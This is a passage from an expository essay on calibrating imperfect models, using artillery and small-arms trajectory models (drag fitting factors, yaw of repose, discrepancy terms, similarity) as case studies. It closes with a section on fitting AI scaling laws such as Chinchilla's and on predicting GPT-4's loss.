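The simulated shell landed 49 m short, an error of 0.6%. A drag factor slightly below 1 would remove that error, but it would also raise the path of the simulated shell, which already went 4 m too high. This suggests that too much drag is not the whole explanation. Muzzle velocity or wind could account for part of the gap, but one shot isn't enough to separate the causes.

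### The modified point mass model

When Dickinson was writing, the laboratory already had a replacement for the simple equations, which Robert Lieske and M. L. Reiter had published in 1966. The modified point mass model still treats the shell as a point, but at every step it also calculates the yaw of repose and the forces that result from it. Baranowski (2013), in *Feasibility analysis of the modified point mass trajectory model*, sets out the version in the NATO standard. Its formula for the yaw of repose simplifies, for small angles, to the proportionality

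yaw of repose ∝ spin × g·cos(slope of path) / (ρV³)

where g is the acceleration due to gravity. A shell near the top of a steep trajectory is slow and in thin air, and both make the yaw larger. If its speed halves while its spin stays the same, the yaw becomes eight times as large. Dickinson's model had to cover this effect by changing C, whereas the newer one calculates it.

In the notation used earlier for the yaw law, the drag in this model is

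D = i·½ρV²S·[C_D0 + C_D2·(Q_D·δ)²]

Ballisticians measure the coefficients C_D0 and C_D2 in a range, and δ now stands for the yaw of repose. The other two numbers are fitting factors. The old form factor i multiplies the whole drag, and Q_D multiplies the yaw. A third factor, f_L, multiplies the lift and so controls the drift. A fourth, Q_M, multiplies the Magnus force, the sideways force behind the Magnus moment described earlier.

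According to Baranowski, fitting factors compensate for forces that the model neglects and for approximations in those it includes. For example, Lieske (1989), in *Determination of Aerodynamic Drag and Exterior Ballistic Trajectory Simulation*, set the yaw factor to 1.2, the normal value for artillery shells, to make up for part of the model's approximations. The model multiplies the yaw by this factor and squares the result, so a factor of 1.2 increases the yaw drag by 44%. For the invented projectile, this raises the total drag coefficient from 0.338 to 0.355 at a yaw of 5 degrees but makes almost no difference at 1 degree.

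Ignoring the shell's wobble is one approximation that would push the factor above 1. A real shell swings around its yaw of repose, especially just after launch, when the yaw in Baranowski's simulations reached about 4 degrees. These swings add drag that the model would miss without the factor. They may not fully explain the value of 1.2, which is used for artillery shells in general and so isn't a measurement of any one shell.

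Analysts adjust i until the calculated range matches the observed range, and f_L until the drift matches. The NATO procedure that Baranowski describes needs at least 50 rounds for each charge, fired in groups of five at five elevations, half with one combination of gun and propellant lot and half with another. The analysts then draw a smooth curve through the factors as a function of elevation. An older edition of the standard recommended a quadratic curve, and the 2009 edition recommended a cubic. So the factors still varied with elevation, even though the model now included yaw. Lieske noted in 1989 that analysts were still matching impact data by varying the ballistic coefficient itself with elevation. Lieske preferred i because it has no units.

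Live firings are expensive, so Baranowski replaced them with a computer simulation of a 155 mm shell, which used the full equations of motion. Baranowski fitted the factors to the simulation at five elevations between about 20 and 65 degrees, then compared the calibrated model with the simulation at many others. The factors greatly reduced the errors in range and drift, and the cubic generally did better than the quadratic. Errors in range and drift were relatively large at about 8 and 70 degrees, outside the fitted elevations, and Baranowski recommended firing tests there too.

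Changes in other conditions caused much smaller errors. Baranowski varied the shell's mass, its muzzle velocity, the air density, the height of the target and the wind, and the errors mostly stayed within a few metres. The largest was 25 m, for steep fire in a strong wind along the line of fire. Since both models used the same aerodynamic coefficients, the comparison isolates the error from simplifying the equations. It cannot show errors that the two models share, such as a wrong drag curve. Factors fitted to real firings would reflect those errors as well.

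### Giving the model's error its own term

Statisticians have a general description of this problem. Kennedy and O’Hagan (2001), in *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Models*, described the usual practice as ad hoc fitting, after which people make predictions as though the fitted values were correct. They proposed a method that carries the remaining uncertainty into the predictions and tries to correct for the model's own inadequacy. It splits every observation into three parts:

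observation = model(x, θ) + discrepancy(x) + noise

x is the condition of the test, such as speed or yaw, and θ stands for the coefficients. The noise varies randomly from shot to shot, but the discrepancy is the same for every shot fired under the same conditions, so averaging more shots does not reduce it. Kennedy and O'Hagan represented the discrepancy by a Gaussian process, which describes an unknown curve without choosing a formula for it. The analyst specifies only how large the curve's values are likely to be and how quickly they can change with x.

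Dickinson's procedure has no discrepancy term, so when the calculated range is wrong, the coefficient is the only part of the equations that can change to correct it. In *Learning about physical parameters*, Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan (2014) studied how this affects coefficients, using an example simple enough to check by hand.

A machine turns effort x into work. The model is a straight line, work = βx, in which β is the machine's efficiency when friction is negligible. Its true value is 0.65. The real machine loses some work to friction, and loses proportionally more as the effort rises:

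work = 0.65x / (1 + 0.05x)

At an effort of 2, for example, the model with the true β gives 1.30, while the real machine delivers 1.18. *Inverting an Imperfect Model* (O'Hagan, 2015) gives the estimates of β from fitting the straight line without a discrepancy term. The figures in brackets are their uncertainties, as calculated from the fit.

| Number of observations | Effort from 0.1 to 2 | Effort from 0.1 to 4 | Effort from 2 to 6 |
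|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.549 (0.063) | 0.562 (0.029) | 0.533 (0.023) |
| 31 | 0.656 (0.038) | 0.570 (0.017) | 0.529 (0.011) |
| 91 | 0.611 (0.021) | 0.571 (0.012) | 0.528 (0.007) |
| Unlimited | 0.605 (0) | 0.565 (0) | 0.529 (0) |

With more observations, the uncertainty shrinks toward zero, but the estimate settles on the wrong value. For efforts between 2 and 6, the estimate misses the true value by about 5 times the stated uncertainty after 11 observations, and by about 17 times after 91. The estimate also depends on where the observations lie, although the machine is the same in every column. The entry 0.656 is close to the true value only by luck, since further observations over the same efforts move the estimate to 0.605.

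*Inference for misspecified models* gives the general result, which does not depend on the particular machine. If no value of the coefficients makes the model correct, the estimate converges on the value that brings the model closest to the data. Which value is closest depends on the conditions that produced the data, so a different set of tests can lead to a different value.

### Why a discrepancy term is not a complete cure

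Adding a discrepancy term to the simple machine made the estimates of β much less certain, and they no longer got worse with more data. But O'Hagan reports that they still missed the true value. For any β, some discrepancy curve makes the total fit perfectly, so no number of observations can determine which β is right. The real machine, for example, delivers 2.17 at an effort of 4. A β of 0.65 with a discrepancy of −0.43 gives that result, and so does a β of 0.50 with a discrepancy of +0.17.

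Outside knowledge about the discrepancy between model and reality can improve the estimate of a coefficient. Friction takes work away, and its effect shrinks as the effort approaches zero, so O'Hagan required the discrepancy to start at zero and then fall, and argued that this should give better estimates. Li and Xiong (2022), in *Physical Parameter Calibration*, instead use the average discrepancy over the tested conditions. In one of their examples, reality is 3x + sin(2πx) for x between 0 and 1, and the model is θx. An ordinary least-squares fit to plentiful data would give a θ of about 2.52. Their method recovered 2.997 on average from 31 observations, close to the true value of 3. The sine wave averages exactly zero, which is the value their method assumes when no better information is available. They show that the method cannot work if the average is left unknown, so a wrong assumption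 about it would produce a wrong θ.

The yaw law gives ballisticians outside knowledge of this sort. Adding it to the model replaces a large part of an unknown discrepancy with a term whose coefficient they can measure in a spark range.

Even without such knowledge, the pattern of errors can be a warning. *Uncertainty quantification in mechanics* (2026) recommends a discrepancy term when the errors left after calibration vary smoothly with the test conditions, since random noise would not vary that way. Dickinson's C values showed this kind of pattern, falling steadily as elevation increased above 45 degrees. The quadratic for C and the later curves for i are, in effect, rough discrepancy terms.

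### A drag model with no yaw term

The same thing can happen with the invented projectile. Suppose its true drag coefficient at Mach 1.47 is

C_D = 0.30 + 5δ²

and the trajectory model has a single constant C_D. Every test shot flies with a δ² of 0.002, a yaw of about 2.6 degrees. The true coefficient is then 0.31, and calibration finds 0.31. The model reproduces the tests perfectly. It would also pass a validation on further shots at the same yaw.

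If the projectile then flies with a δ² of 0.02 (a yaw of about 8 degrees), the true drag coefficient is 0.40. The model still uses 0.31, which is 22.5% too low. At 500 m/s, it predicts 373 N of drag instead of the actual 481 N.

More test shots at the same yaw would not help. If individual shots scatter by 0.0025, the average of four has a standard error of 0.00125, and the average of 100 has a standard error of 0.00025. The 100 shots leave almost no doubt that the coefficient is 0.31 at the tested yaw, but the error in the new condition is 0.09, or 360 times the standard error. A single shot at the larger yaw would be more useful than the 96 extra shots because it would show that the coefficient is not constant.

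### Is a compensating factor good enough?

An artilleryman could reasonably object that the crew needs to know where the shell will land, not the true value of C_D0. Dickinson made a similar judgement in 1967, writing that the simple model was accurate enough for artillery firing tables. Statisticians also distinguish physical parameters, whose true values people want to know, from tuning parameters, which exist only to make a model fit. Li and Xiong explain that the right value of a tuning parameter is the one that fits best.

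The worked example gives this argument some support by showing that a correct coefficient can make a wrong model's predictions worse. In a model with no yaw term, the physically correct zero-yaw coefficient of 0.30 predicts the test shots 3% too low, while the compensating value of 0.31 predicts them exactly. At the larger yaw, 0.31 still has a slightly smaller error, 22.5% compared with 25%.

O’Hagan's second example supports it as well, up to a point. An object in a hot medium warms up and then cools as the medium cools. A simplified model, fitted to 91 observations, estimates how fast the object heats at first and how hot it eventually gets:

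| Period observed | Initial heating rate (true value 10) | Peak temperature (true value 12.17) | Time of peak (true value 2.24) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 1 | 10.57 | 19.42 | 5.00 |
| 0.2 to 2 | 11.11 | 14.75 | 3.61 |
| 0.4 to 4 | 12.77 | 11.85 | 2.52 |

The fit in the last row used observations that covered the time of the peak. Its peak temperature is the most accurate, less than 3% too low, so anyone who only wanted the peak would choose it, but its heating rate is the least accurate, 28% too high. The fit in the first row has the most accurate heating rate, but its observations stopped well before the peak, and it predicts a peak temperature 60% too high.

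A compensating factor therefore works as long as the error it compensates for stays the same. If every future shot of the invented projectile flies at a yaw of 2.6 degrees, a factor of 0.31 will work. If the yaw changes, the missing drag changes too, but the factor stays at 0.31. A discrepancy term has the same limit. *Prediction based on the Kennedy-O'Hagan calibration model* (2017) found that the method is more dependable for predictions than for estimating coefficients. In O'Hagan's simple machine, though, where all the observations were at efforts up to 4, adding observations improved the prediction at an effort of 1.5 but not at 6, which is outside the range of the data.

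This also explains the mixed results of Baranowski's test. The equations of the modified point mass model include air density and wind, so when these changed, the model recalculated most of their effects, and the error that the factors had to correct changed little. At elevations beyond the fitted range, that error did change, and the polynomials had not been fitted to any data there.

Dickinson's C is more likely to be wrong in untested conditions, because it varies only with elevation, while the drag it corrects for is caused by yaw. Suppose analysts fit C at sea level and a crew then fires at the same steep elevation from a plateau at 3,000 m, where the air density is 0.91 kg/m³ instead of 1.225. At the same speed and spin, the yaw of repose is about 35% larger, and the increase in the drag coefficient due to yaw, which is proportional to the square of the yaw, is about 81% larger. C doesn't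 account for this change because the elevation is the same. The modified point mass model would recalculate the yaw from the new density, so its fitting factors would have much less to correct.

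## Where ballistic coefficients transfer to untested firings and where they fail

When a gun crew moves to a plateau at 3,000 m, the trajectory program adjusts for the thinner air but still uses the C_D0 and C_D2 that ballisticians measured near sea level. The justification is similarity, the principle that under certain conditions air flows around two projectiles in the same pattern and their coefficients are equal. Similarity covers only the coefficients, so a prediction can still fail if the model gets the yaw wrong, if the drag depends on something the model leaves out, or if the test shots don't represent the real flight well.

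### Why one drag curve serves many conditions

For a projectile of a given shape at a given yaw, drag depends on five quantities: the speed V, the diameter d, the air density ρ, the speed of sound a, and the air's viscosity μ, which is its resistance to shearing. Trying ten values of each would take 100,000 shots. Fortunately, a physical law must hold whatever units people use, so the five quantities can affect the drag coefficient only through combinations that have no units. There are two:

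Mach number = V/a

Reynolds number = ρVd/μ

Two projectiles with the same shape, yaw, Mach number and Reynolds number therefore have the same drag coefficient, even if they differ in size and speed and fly through different air. Suppose an engineer makes a half-size copy of the invented projectile and fires it at 500 m/s through air at the same temperature but twice the density. Halving the diameter and doubling the density leaves the Reynolds number unchanged, and the Mach number is still 1.47, so C_D is still 0.30. The copy has a quarter of the frontal area and the air is twice as dense, so the drag is half of 361 N, or about 180 N.

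On the plateau, only the Mach number can be kept the same. The air at 3,000 m is colder, which lowers the speed of sound from 340 m/s to about 329 m/s, so the full-size projectile is at Mach 1.47 when it flies at 483 m/s. Its Reynolds number is then about 2.6 million, compared with 3.4 million at sea level, so the two flows are not strictly similar. But the experiment on drag and air density mentioned earlier indicated that the Reynolds number has little effect over this range, so ballisticians leave it out and plot the drag coefficient against Mach number alone. With C_D still at 0.30, the drag on the plateau is about 250 N.

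Spin adds one more combination, the spin ratio pd/V, where p is the spin rate in radians per second. It matters for stability but has little effect on drag at zero yaw.

### Evidence that drag transfers

Lieske's 1989 analysis of the M864, a 155 mm shell, supplied the yaw factor of 1.2 and also provided a useful test of similarity. The M864 normally carries a small burning unit in its base, but three of the test shells had inert units. The crew fired each of these three with a different propelling charge at an elevation of about 42 degrees, and a Doppler radar tracked them. A stronger charge sends the shell higher, so the three shells passed through the same Mach numbers at different heights, in air of different densities. Their drag coefficients, plotted against Mach number, showed what Lieske called "excellent agreement". Three shells are a small sample, and Lieske gave no figure for the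 remaining differences.

Silton and Howell (2010), in *Aerodynamic and Flight Dynamic Characteristics of 5.56-mm Ammunition*, fired the M855, a 5.56 mm rifle bullet, through the 100 m indoor range at Aberdeen at several speeds to find out how it behaves at distances of up to 600 m. They had planned their slowest shots, at Mach 1.5, to represent a bullet 600 m from the muzzle. When they recalculated the trajectory with revised drag data, they found that the bullet slows to Mach 1.5 at about 450 m and to Mach 1.2 at 600 m, so they had to fire an extra series.

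The recalculated speed agrees with earlier tests in which bullets flew the full distance. In *Aerodynamic and Flight Dynamic Characteristics of the New Family of 5.56mm NATO*, McCoy (1985) moved the gun back and photographed M855 bullets after 300, 600 and 800 m of real flight. The bullets were travelling at about Mach 1.2 at 600 m and about Mach 1.9 at 300 m. The 300 m speed fits between the later estimates of Mach 2.2 at 200 m and Mach 1.7 at 400 m. A comparison with such rounded figures could miss an error of a few percent, but it would have shown that the original estimate of Mach 1.5 at 600 m was wrong.

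Agreement between two computer programs is weaker evidence. Corriveau (2017), in *Validation of the NATO Armaments Ballistic Kernel for use in small-arms fire*, compared NATO's modified point mass program with a program that solves the full equations of motion. The comparison covered 20 scenarios for a 7.62 mm sniper bullet, with temperatures from −40 °C to 49 °C, distances from 300 to 1,200 m, and altitudes from sea level to over 3,600 m. The two programs' impact speeds differed by less than 0.6% in 19 of the scenarios. Corriveau cites a definition of validation as comparison with experimental results, but no shots were fired in the 20 scenarios. Both programs also used the same coefficients, which radar tracks had helped to refine, so the comparison is limited in the same way as Baranowski's.

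In the remaining hot, humid scenario, the two programs' impact speeds differed by 2%. One program used the actual air temperature of 44 °C, while the other used 53.6 °C, which was adjusted for humidity. Corriveau attributes the difference to the Mach number, which determines the drag coefficient. A rough calculation suggests that air density mattered more. At the same pressure, air at 44 °C is 3% denser than air at 53.6 °C, and 3% more drag over the scenario's 800 m would reduce the impact speed by about 9 m/s. The actual difference was 8 m/s, so a program with a correct drag curve can still predict the wrong trajectory if its air density is wrong.

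### Steep fire and the yaw of repose

At every step, the modified point mass model assumes the shell has already settled at the calculated yaw of repose, though a real shell takes time to settle. Its nose swings in two circular motions, one fast and one slow, like a wobbling top. If the yaw of repose changes little during one slow swing, the nose follows it closely and the assumption causes little error.

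Near the top of a steep path, the assumption breaks down. The shell is moving slowly, so gravity bends its path quickly and the yaw of repose changes fast. At the same time, the slow swing becomes even slower, because thin air at low speed exerts only a weak turning force on the nose. Murphy (1971), in *Gravity-Induced Angular Motion of a Spinning Missile*, worked out when this matters. In the simplest case, with no drag and no damping, Murphy's equations imply that at the top of the path

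yaw of repose (in radians) = turning rate of the path / rate of the slow swing

A yaw of 2 degrees is 0.035 radians, so the path turns at 3.5% of the rate of the slow swing, or about 13 degrees during one full 360-degree swing. With a yaw of 8.5 degrees, it would turn by about 53 degrees, and the shell could no longer settle before conditions changed.

The mismatch starts a slow coning motion that continues as the shell comes down. Murphy concluded that the steady calculation is good if the yaw of repose at the top of the trajectory stays below about 8 degrees. Pope (1985) applied the theory to shells of interest to the Australian Army in *Breakdown of the Modified Point Mass Model for High Elevation Trajectories*. The coning motion reaches about 0.75 degrees when the yaw at the top is 6 degrees, falls to zero at 8.5 degrees, reaches 1 degree when the yaw is almost 10, and then grows rapidly.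 Pope therefore took 8.5 degrees as the critical value.

In one of Murphy's examples, a mortar shell had a yaw of repose of about 20 degrees at the top of its trajectory. The theory predicted a coning motion of 15 degrees before damping, and a numerical solution of the full equations gave about 12 degrees on the way down. With the invented projectile's C_D2 of 5, a coning yaw of 12 degrees would raise C_D from 0.30 to 0.52.

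The coning motion affects the range much more than it affects the drift. The nose points in every direction in turn, so the sideways forces nearly cancel. The added drag accumulates because it depends on the square of the yaw, so the real shell falls short of the model's prediction. Most of this shortfall comes from the descent, because at the top of its path the shell is too slow for a change in its drag coefficient to matter much.

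Pope calculated the gun elevation at which each of four shells reaches the critical yaw, using its largest propelling charge:

| Shell | Diameter | Muzzle velocity | Critical elevation |
|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | 105 mm | 464.8 m/s | 66.6° |
| L31 | 105 mm | 708.0 m/s | 65.2° |
| M483A1 | 155 mm | 643.0 m/s | 64.7° |
| L15 | 155 mm | 826.2 m/s | 63.5° |

A few more degrees of elevation make a large difference to the yaw at the top of the trajectory. At 70 degrees of elevation, the yaw there is 14.5 degrees for the M1 and more than 30 degrees for the L15.

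Crews very rarely fire this steeply, but Pope was mainly concerned about how steep shots affect calibration. Firing tables generally go up to 70 degrees, and the trials behind them often took up to 20% of their data, "sometimes even more", from elevations between 65 and 70 degrees. Analysts fitted the model to all the data together. Pope warned that errors from the steep shots would distort the fit at low and moderate elevations, especially through the factor that multiplies yaw drag.

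A simple example shows how. Suppose analysts fit one yaw-drag factor to ten groups of shots. In eight groups at ordinary elevations, yaw drag shortens the range by 50 m, and the model is correct with a factor of 1. In two steep groups, the model predicts a loss of 200 m with the same factor, but the coning motion makes the real loss 300 m, so these groups would need a factor of 1.5. The least-squares fit is

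factor = (8 × 50² × 1 + 2 × 200² × 1.5) / (8 × 50² + 2 × 200²) = 1.4

The steep groups are only 20% of the data, but adding them moves the factor 80% of the way to the value that fits them, because range is more sensitive to the factor at steep elevations. Before the analysts added the steep shots, the model predicted the 50 m loss at ordinary elevations exactly. It now predicts a loss of 70 m there, so its ranges are 20 m too short. In the steep groups, its ranges are still 20 m too long.

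Murphy proposed a revised model that adds the coning yaw to the drag on the way down. According to Pope, nobody had followed up the idea by 1985, mainly because crews rarely used such elevations. Pope suggested the simpler remedy of keeping both trials and calibration below the critical elevation, which narrows the tested range to improve predictions inside it.

Ballisticians can find this kind of failure without test firings by having a program flag any trajectory on which the calculated yaw of repose exceeds 8.5 degrees. The flag should depend on yaw rather than elevation, because an elevation that is safe at sea level may not be safe on the 3,000 m plateau. With the same speed and spin at the top of the trajectory, a yaw of 6.5 degrees at sea level becomes about 8.8 degrees there. Solving the full equations for a few steep trajectories then gives the size of the error. Neither Murphy nor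 Pope compared the theory with real firings, so the 8.5-degree limit is only calculated.

Steep test shots can also reveal the problem if analysts plot the errors against elevation before they let any fitting factor vary with elevation, since a factor that varies this way can absorb the error. Baranowski's large errors at about 70 degrees may have come partly from this coning motion. No number of shots at 45 degrees can reveal it, because the shell has time to settle on those paths.

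### The M864 and the missing variable

The model's drag curve for the M864 lacked a variable. Air cannot close in fully behind a shell's flat base, and the low pressure there pulls the shell backwards. This is called base drag. The M864's base-burn unit feeds hot gas into this region, which raises the pressure and extends the range. The unit burns 1.21 kg of fuel in a shell of about 47 kg.

The burning breaks the conditions for similarity. Suppose a shell has a drag coefficient of 0.30 at Mach 1.5, of which 0.12 is base drag, and the burning gas removes half of the base drag. The coefficient is then 0.24 while the unit burns and 0.30 afterwards, although the shape and Mach number are the same. A curve of drag coefficient against Mach number has only one value at Mach 1.5, so it must be wrong before burnout, after it, or both.

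Besides the three inert shells, Lieske analysed nine with live units, fired with the same three charges at elevations of about 28, 42 and 65 degrees. For each moment of flight, Lieske calculated how much of the estimated base drag the burning had removed:

reduction = (C_D with inert unit − C_D measured) / C_D of the base

A reduction of 0 means the burning has no effect, and 1 means it removes all the base drag. Anything above 1 means the unit is pushing the shell forward. The measured reduction was consistently around 0.5. It began about a second after firing and ended after about 33 seconds, slightly later than the designed burn time of 30 seconds.

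The reduction followed the time of flight closely. It was also somewhat larger at higher elevations, which suggested that air pressure mattered, since those shells climbed into thinner air. Lieske fitted the formula

reduction = f₂(t) + 0.30·(P₀ − P)/P₀

where t is the time since firing, f₂ is a curve fitted to the data, P is the local air pressure and P₀ is the standard pressure at sea level. At half the standard pressure, the second term adds 0.15.

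When Lieske plotted the errors of an earlier fit against Mach number, a trend remained. Lieske removed the trend by changing the estimate of base drag, raising it by 25% below Mach 0.9 and lowering it by 11% at Mach 2. The errors then showed no consistent trend with time, Mach number or pressure. So Lieske could model the drag reduction from time and pressure, without Mach number, but only after fitting a base drag curve that depended on Mach number.

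The remaining errors had a root mean square of 0.12, which is large for a quantity of about 0.5. The results were irregular near the speed of sound and varied most at the highest elevation. The errors were measured on the same nine shots used to fit the formula, so they do not validate it.

Lieske chose shots with three charges and three elevations, so the shells reached the same Mach number at different times, and no curve of drag against Mach number alone could fit them all. This revealed that a variable was missing. If the crew had fired every live shell with the same charge at the same elevation, each would have reached a given Mach number at about the same time and height. A single curve could then have fitted all the data, but it would have included the effect of the burning without revealing it, just as the model with no yaw term in the earlier example included yaw drag.

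Testers can check a fitted model by varying the test conditions independently and plotting the errors against every quantity that might matter, including those not in the model. This check cannot detect the effect of a condition that stayed the same in every shot. The M864 shots, for example, all took place at Yuma Proving Ground in Arizona in May 1987, so their data would not show whether the base-burn unit burns more slowly in the cold.

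The check also cannot easily separate the effects of quantities that change together. Air pressure, density and temperature all fall as a shell climbs, so nine shots at one site can hardly show which of them affects the burning. Lieske described the effect of pressure as "apparent" and assumed the form of the pressure term. If temperature or density were the real cause, the formula could still work at Yuma and fail in another climate.

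### The M855 and slow shots as a substitute for distance

Silton and Howell fired slow bullets because measuring yaw at real distances is expensive. A bullet that leaves the muzzle at Mach 2.6 slows to Mach 1.2 by 600 m. With less powder, the bullet leaves the gun at Mach 1.2, and a crew can photograph its whole flight indoors. The final analysis used 38 such shots at five speeds. The crew fired some of the bullets through sheets of angled cardboard to make them yaw more.

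These slow shots matched the Mach number of a bullet that has slowed over a long flight, but not its spin, because on an indoor range the barrel sets the ratio of spin to speed. This barrel turned a bullet once every 7 inches (178 mm). The table compares the calculated spin of a slow shot from this barrel with Silton and Howell's estimate for a bullet that has flown the real distance. The calculation uses a speed of sound of 340 m/s.

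| Distance represented | Mach number | Spin of the slow indoor shot | Spin after real flight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 m | 2.24 | about 26,900 rad/s | 30,171 rad/s |
| 400 m | 1.7 | about 20,400 rad/s | 27,319 rad/s |
| 600 m | 1.2 | about 14,400 rad/s | 24,448 rad/s |

At 600 m, the real bullet spins about 70% faster than its indoor substitute. This difference had little effect on the drag measurements, and the new drag coefficients agreed with those McCoy published in 1985. It did affect the yaw, because spin stabilises a bullet. The usual measure of this stability is proportional to the square of the spin ratio, so the real bullet's value at 600 m is nearly three times the indoor shot's.

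Silton and Howell wanted to predict the limit-cycle yaw, which is the yaw at which a bullet's slow swing neither grows nor shrinks. At some speeds, the air makes the swing grow when the yaw is small and shrink when it is large, so the yaw tends towards this value. The limit-cycle yaw adds drag and can change how the bullet behaves on impact.

From the indoor shots, Silton and Howell predicted a limit-cycle yaw of about 2 degrees at the speed a bullet has at 400 m, and about 4 degrees at its speed at 600 m. They then repeated the stability calculation with the spin a bullet would have after real flight. With that spin, the predicted limit-cycle yaw was about half a degree lower and might first appear further from the gun.

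McCoy had measured the yaw at real distances, with ten M855 bullets at 300 m, ten at 600 m and fifteen at 800 m. Silton and Howell read his results as showing that a limit-cycle yaw similar to the indoor one did not appear until about 600 m. McCoy found that the yaw had grown to about 6 degrees by 800 m. The uncorrected indoor shots had therefore put the onset of the yaw too close to the gun but given nearly the right size. The matched-spin correction moved the onset in the right direction, farther from the gun.

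The correction still assumes that coefficients transfer from one spin rate to another, because Silton and Howell changed the spin in the equations but kept the coefficients from the slowly spinning shots. They cited earlier work in which small changes in spin had little effect on the coefficients of 5.56 mm bullets, but it isn't clear that a 70% difference counts as small. Barrels with a tighter twist would have produced the right spin and made the correction unnecessary.

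The coefficients did worse when Silton and Howell used them to simulate the complete flight, from the muzzle to 600 m. They had first confirmed that the simulation could reproduce the yaw seen indoors at each speed. Over the full distance, it correctly showed the yaw from launch dying away, but the simulated yaw then barely grew again and was still below 1 degree at 600 m. The bullets in McCoy's test had developed a substantial yaw by that distance.

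Part of the reason is that a limit cycle describes the size at which the yaw settles, not how long it takes to get there. If a yaw of 0.1 degrees grew by 0.5% with every metre, it would need about 740 m to reach 4 degrees. In the simulation, the yaw grew too slowly to reach the limit cycle in the remaining distance. The indoor shots had not depended on such growth, because the launch had already given them a yaw of several degrees. Something must have disturbed the real bullets in flight, or made their yaw grow faster than the coefficients implied. Silton and Howell suggested that the bullets' mass might be slightly off-centre, but they lacked the instruments to check and left the discrepancy unexplained.

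A short calculation before the firings would have exposed the wrong spin. It compares the quantities that similarity depends on, using their values in the test and in real flight. McCoy had done something close to this in 1985, when he noted that the low stability of reduced-charge shots would never occur in the field because soldiers never fire these bullets at reduced speed. More indoor shots from the same barrel would have made the coefficients more precise, but every shot would have had the same wrong spin.

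No check on the indoor data could have revealed the second problem. The coefficients reproduced every indoor flight well, and the simulation passed its test at each speed separately. The error in the complete prediction appeared only in comparison with bullets that had flown 600 m, and few bullets have such data. In the 1988 study of match bullets, McCoy used about 90 m of measured flight to predict a limit-cycle yaw of about 2 degrees above the speed of sound and 4 to 5 degrees below it. Nobody had measured the yaw of those bullets at long range, and McCoy recommended a long-range test to verify the prediction.

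## Predicting AI capability from fitted curves

Training a leading AI model costs too much to repeat, so developers rely on scaling curves fitted to small models. Outside evaluators usually cannot see the training runs, so they fit their curves to test scores. Both groups extrapolate much further than Davis and colleagues did with their telemetry coefficients. OpenAI, for example, predicted GPT-4's loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computation.

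### Scaling laws

In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in an enormous body of text. Loss measures how badly it predicts. If p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next, the loss is the average of −ln p over many tokens. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 0.5 would have a loss of 0.69, and a perfect predictor would have a loss of 0. Some writers call this log-perplexity.

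The simple relation given earlier, L = a·C^(−b), depends only on computation. A fuller scaling law separates the size of the model from the amount of text:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and D is the number of tokens in the training text. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited text, since nobody can predict text perfectly. A and α determine how much loss comes from the model's limited size, and B and β do the same for the limited text. Researchers choose N and D for each small model, measure L, and look for the five coefficients that best fit the formula to the measurements.

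Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind did this in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, published in 2022. They trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, and found E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. DeepMind already had a large model, Gopher, with 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens of training text. For Gopher the formula gives

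L = 1.69 + 0.052 + 0.251 = 1.99

Most of the avoidable loss came from having too little text. For a model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, which takes roughly the same computation, the formula gives

L = 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 = 1.94

DeepMind trained that model, Chinchilla, and it scored higher than Gopher on most of the tests used for both. Chinchilla was more than four times the size of the largest model in the fit, so this was a successful extrapolation.

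OpenAI extrapolated much further to predict GPT-4's performance. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* of 2023, its researchers fitted a power law plus a constant to the losses of small models and predicted GPT-4's final loss shortly after its training began. They measured loss on the company's own code, which they had kept out of the training data, and the final loss closely matched the prediction. They also used models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's computation to predict how often it would solve a selection of programming problems.

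The small models shared GPT-4's training methods, which probably mattered more to the prediction than how far the curve was extrapolated. The ballistic equivalent is firing the same shell at a new speed. Still, the "GPT-4 Technical Report" notes that some abilities were hard to predict. On one test of reasoning about past gambles, larger models had scored worse than smaller ones until GPT-4 reversed the trend.

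### Why two laboratories found different exponents

For a fixed amount of computation, a developer can train a larger model on less text or a smaller one on more. Training takes roughly 6·N·D arithmetic operations, so the best choice is the N that minimises the loss while N times D stays constant. In the formula above, this gives

best N ∝ C^(β/(α+β))

With Hoffmann's published coefficients, the exponent relating the best model size to computation is about 0.45. Two other methods in the same study gave 0.49 and 0.50. Two years earlier, in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Jared Kaplan and colleagues had found 0.73. A developer using Kaplan's exponent with 100 times more computation would make the model 29 times larger and train it on only 3.5 times more text. With an exponent of 0.50, both would grow tenfold.

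In *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024), Tim Pearce and Jinyeop Song traced much of the disagreement to how parameters were counted. Kaplan's group had left out the embedding parameters, which convert each token into numbers that the model can process. A small model with 8 layers, a width of 512 and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has about 25 million parameters in its layers and 26 million in its embeddings, so leaving out the embeddings roughly halves the count. For a model with 96 layers, a width of 12,288 and the same vocabulary, it reduces the count by less than half a percent.

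The omission therefore bends the curve at the small end, where most of the Kaplan group's models were. When Pearce and Song simulated the Chinchilla study with small models and Kaplan's way of counting, they got an exponent close to Kaplan's. Similarly, the fitted efficiency of O'Hagan's simple machine depended on which efforts the tests had covered. Tomer Porian and colleagues, also in 2024, reproduced Kaplan's result and found further causes: the computation in the model's last layer, the length of the warm-up at the start of training, and optimiser settings that should have changed with model size.

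Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues later corrected Hoffmann's coefficients by recovering the measurements from one of the published graphs and fitting the formula again. They found E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, α = 0.35 and β = 0.37. They also calculated that uncertainties as narrow as the published ones would have required more than 600,000 training runs.

B is five times larger in the new fit, yet the predictions for Chinchilla are 1.97 and 1.94, less than 2% apart. For a model with 100 times Chinchilla's parameters and training text, the predictions differ more, at 1.85 and 1.75. As in Burchett's simulated flights, several sets of coefficients can reproduce the same tests almost equally well, and the choice among them begins to matter outside the tested range.

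### The acceleration of 2026

On 22 November 2026 OpenAI published a record of its models' loss. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, its chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argued that developers should use loss to compare models and set shared safety standards. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and 0.76 for a model that had started to produce groundbreaking mathematics.

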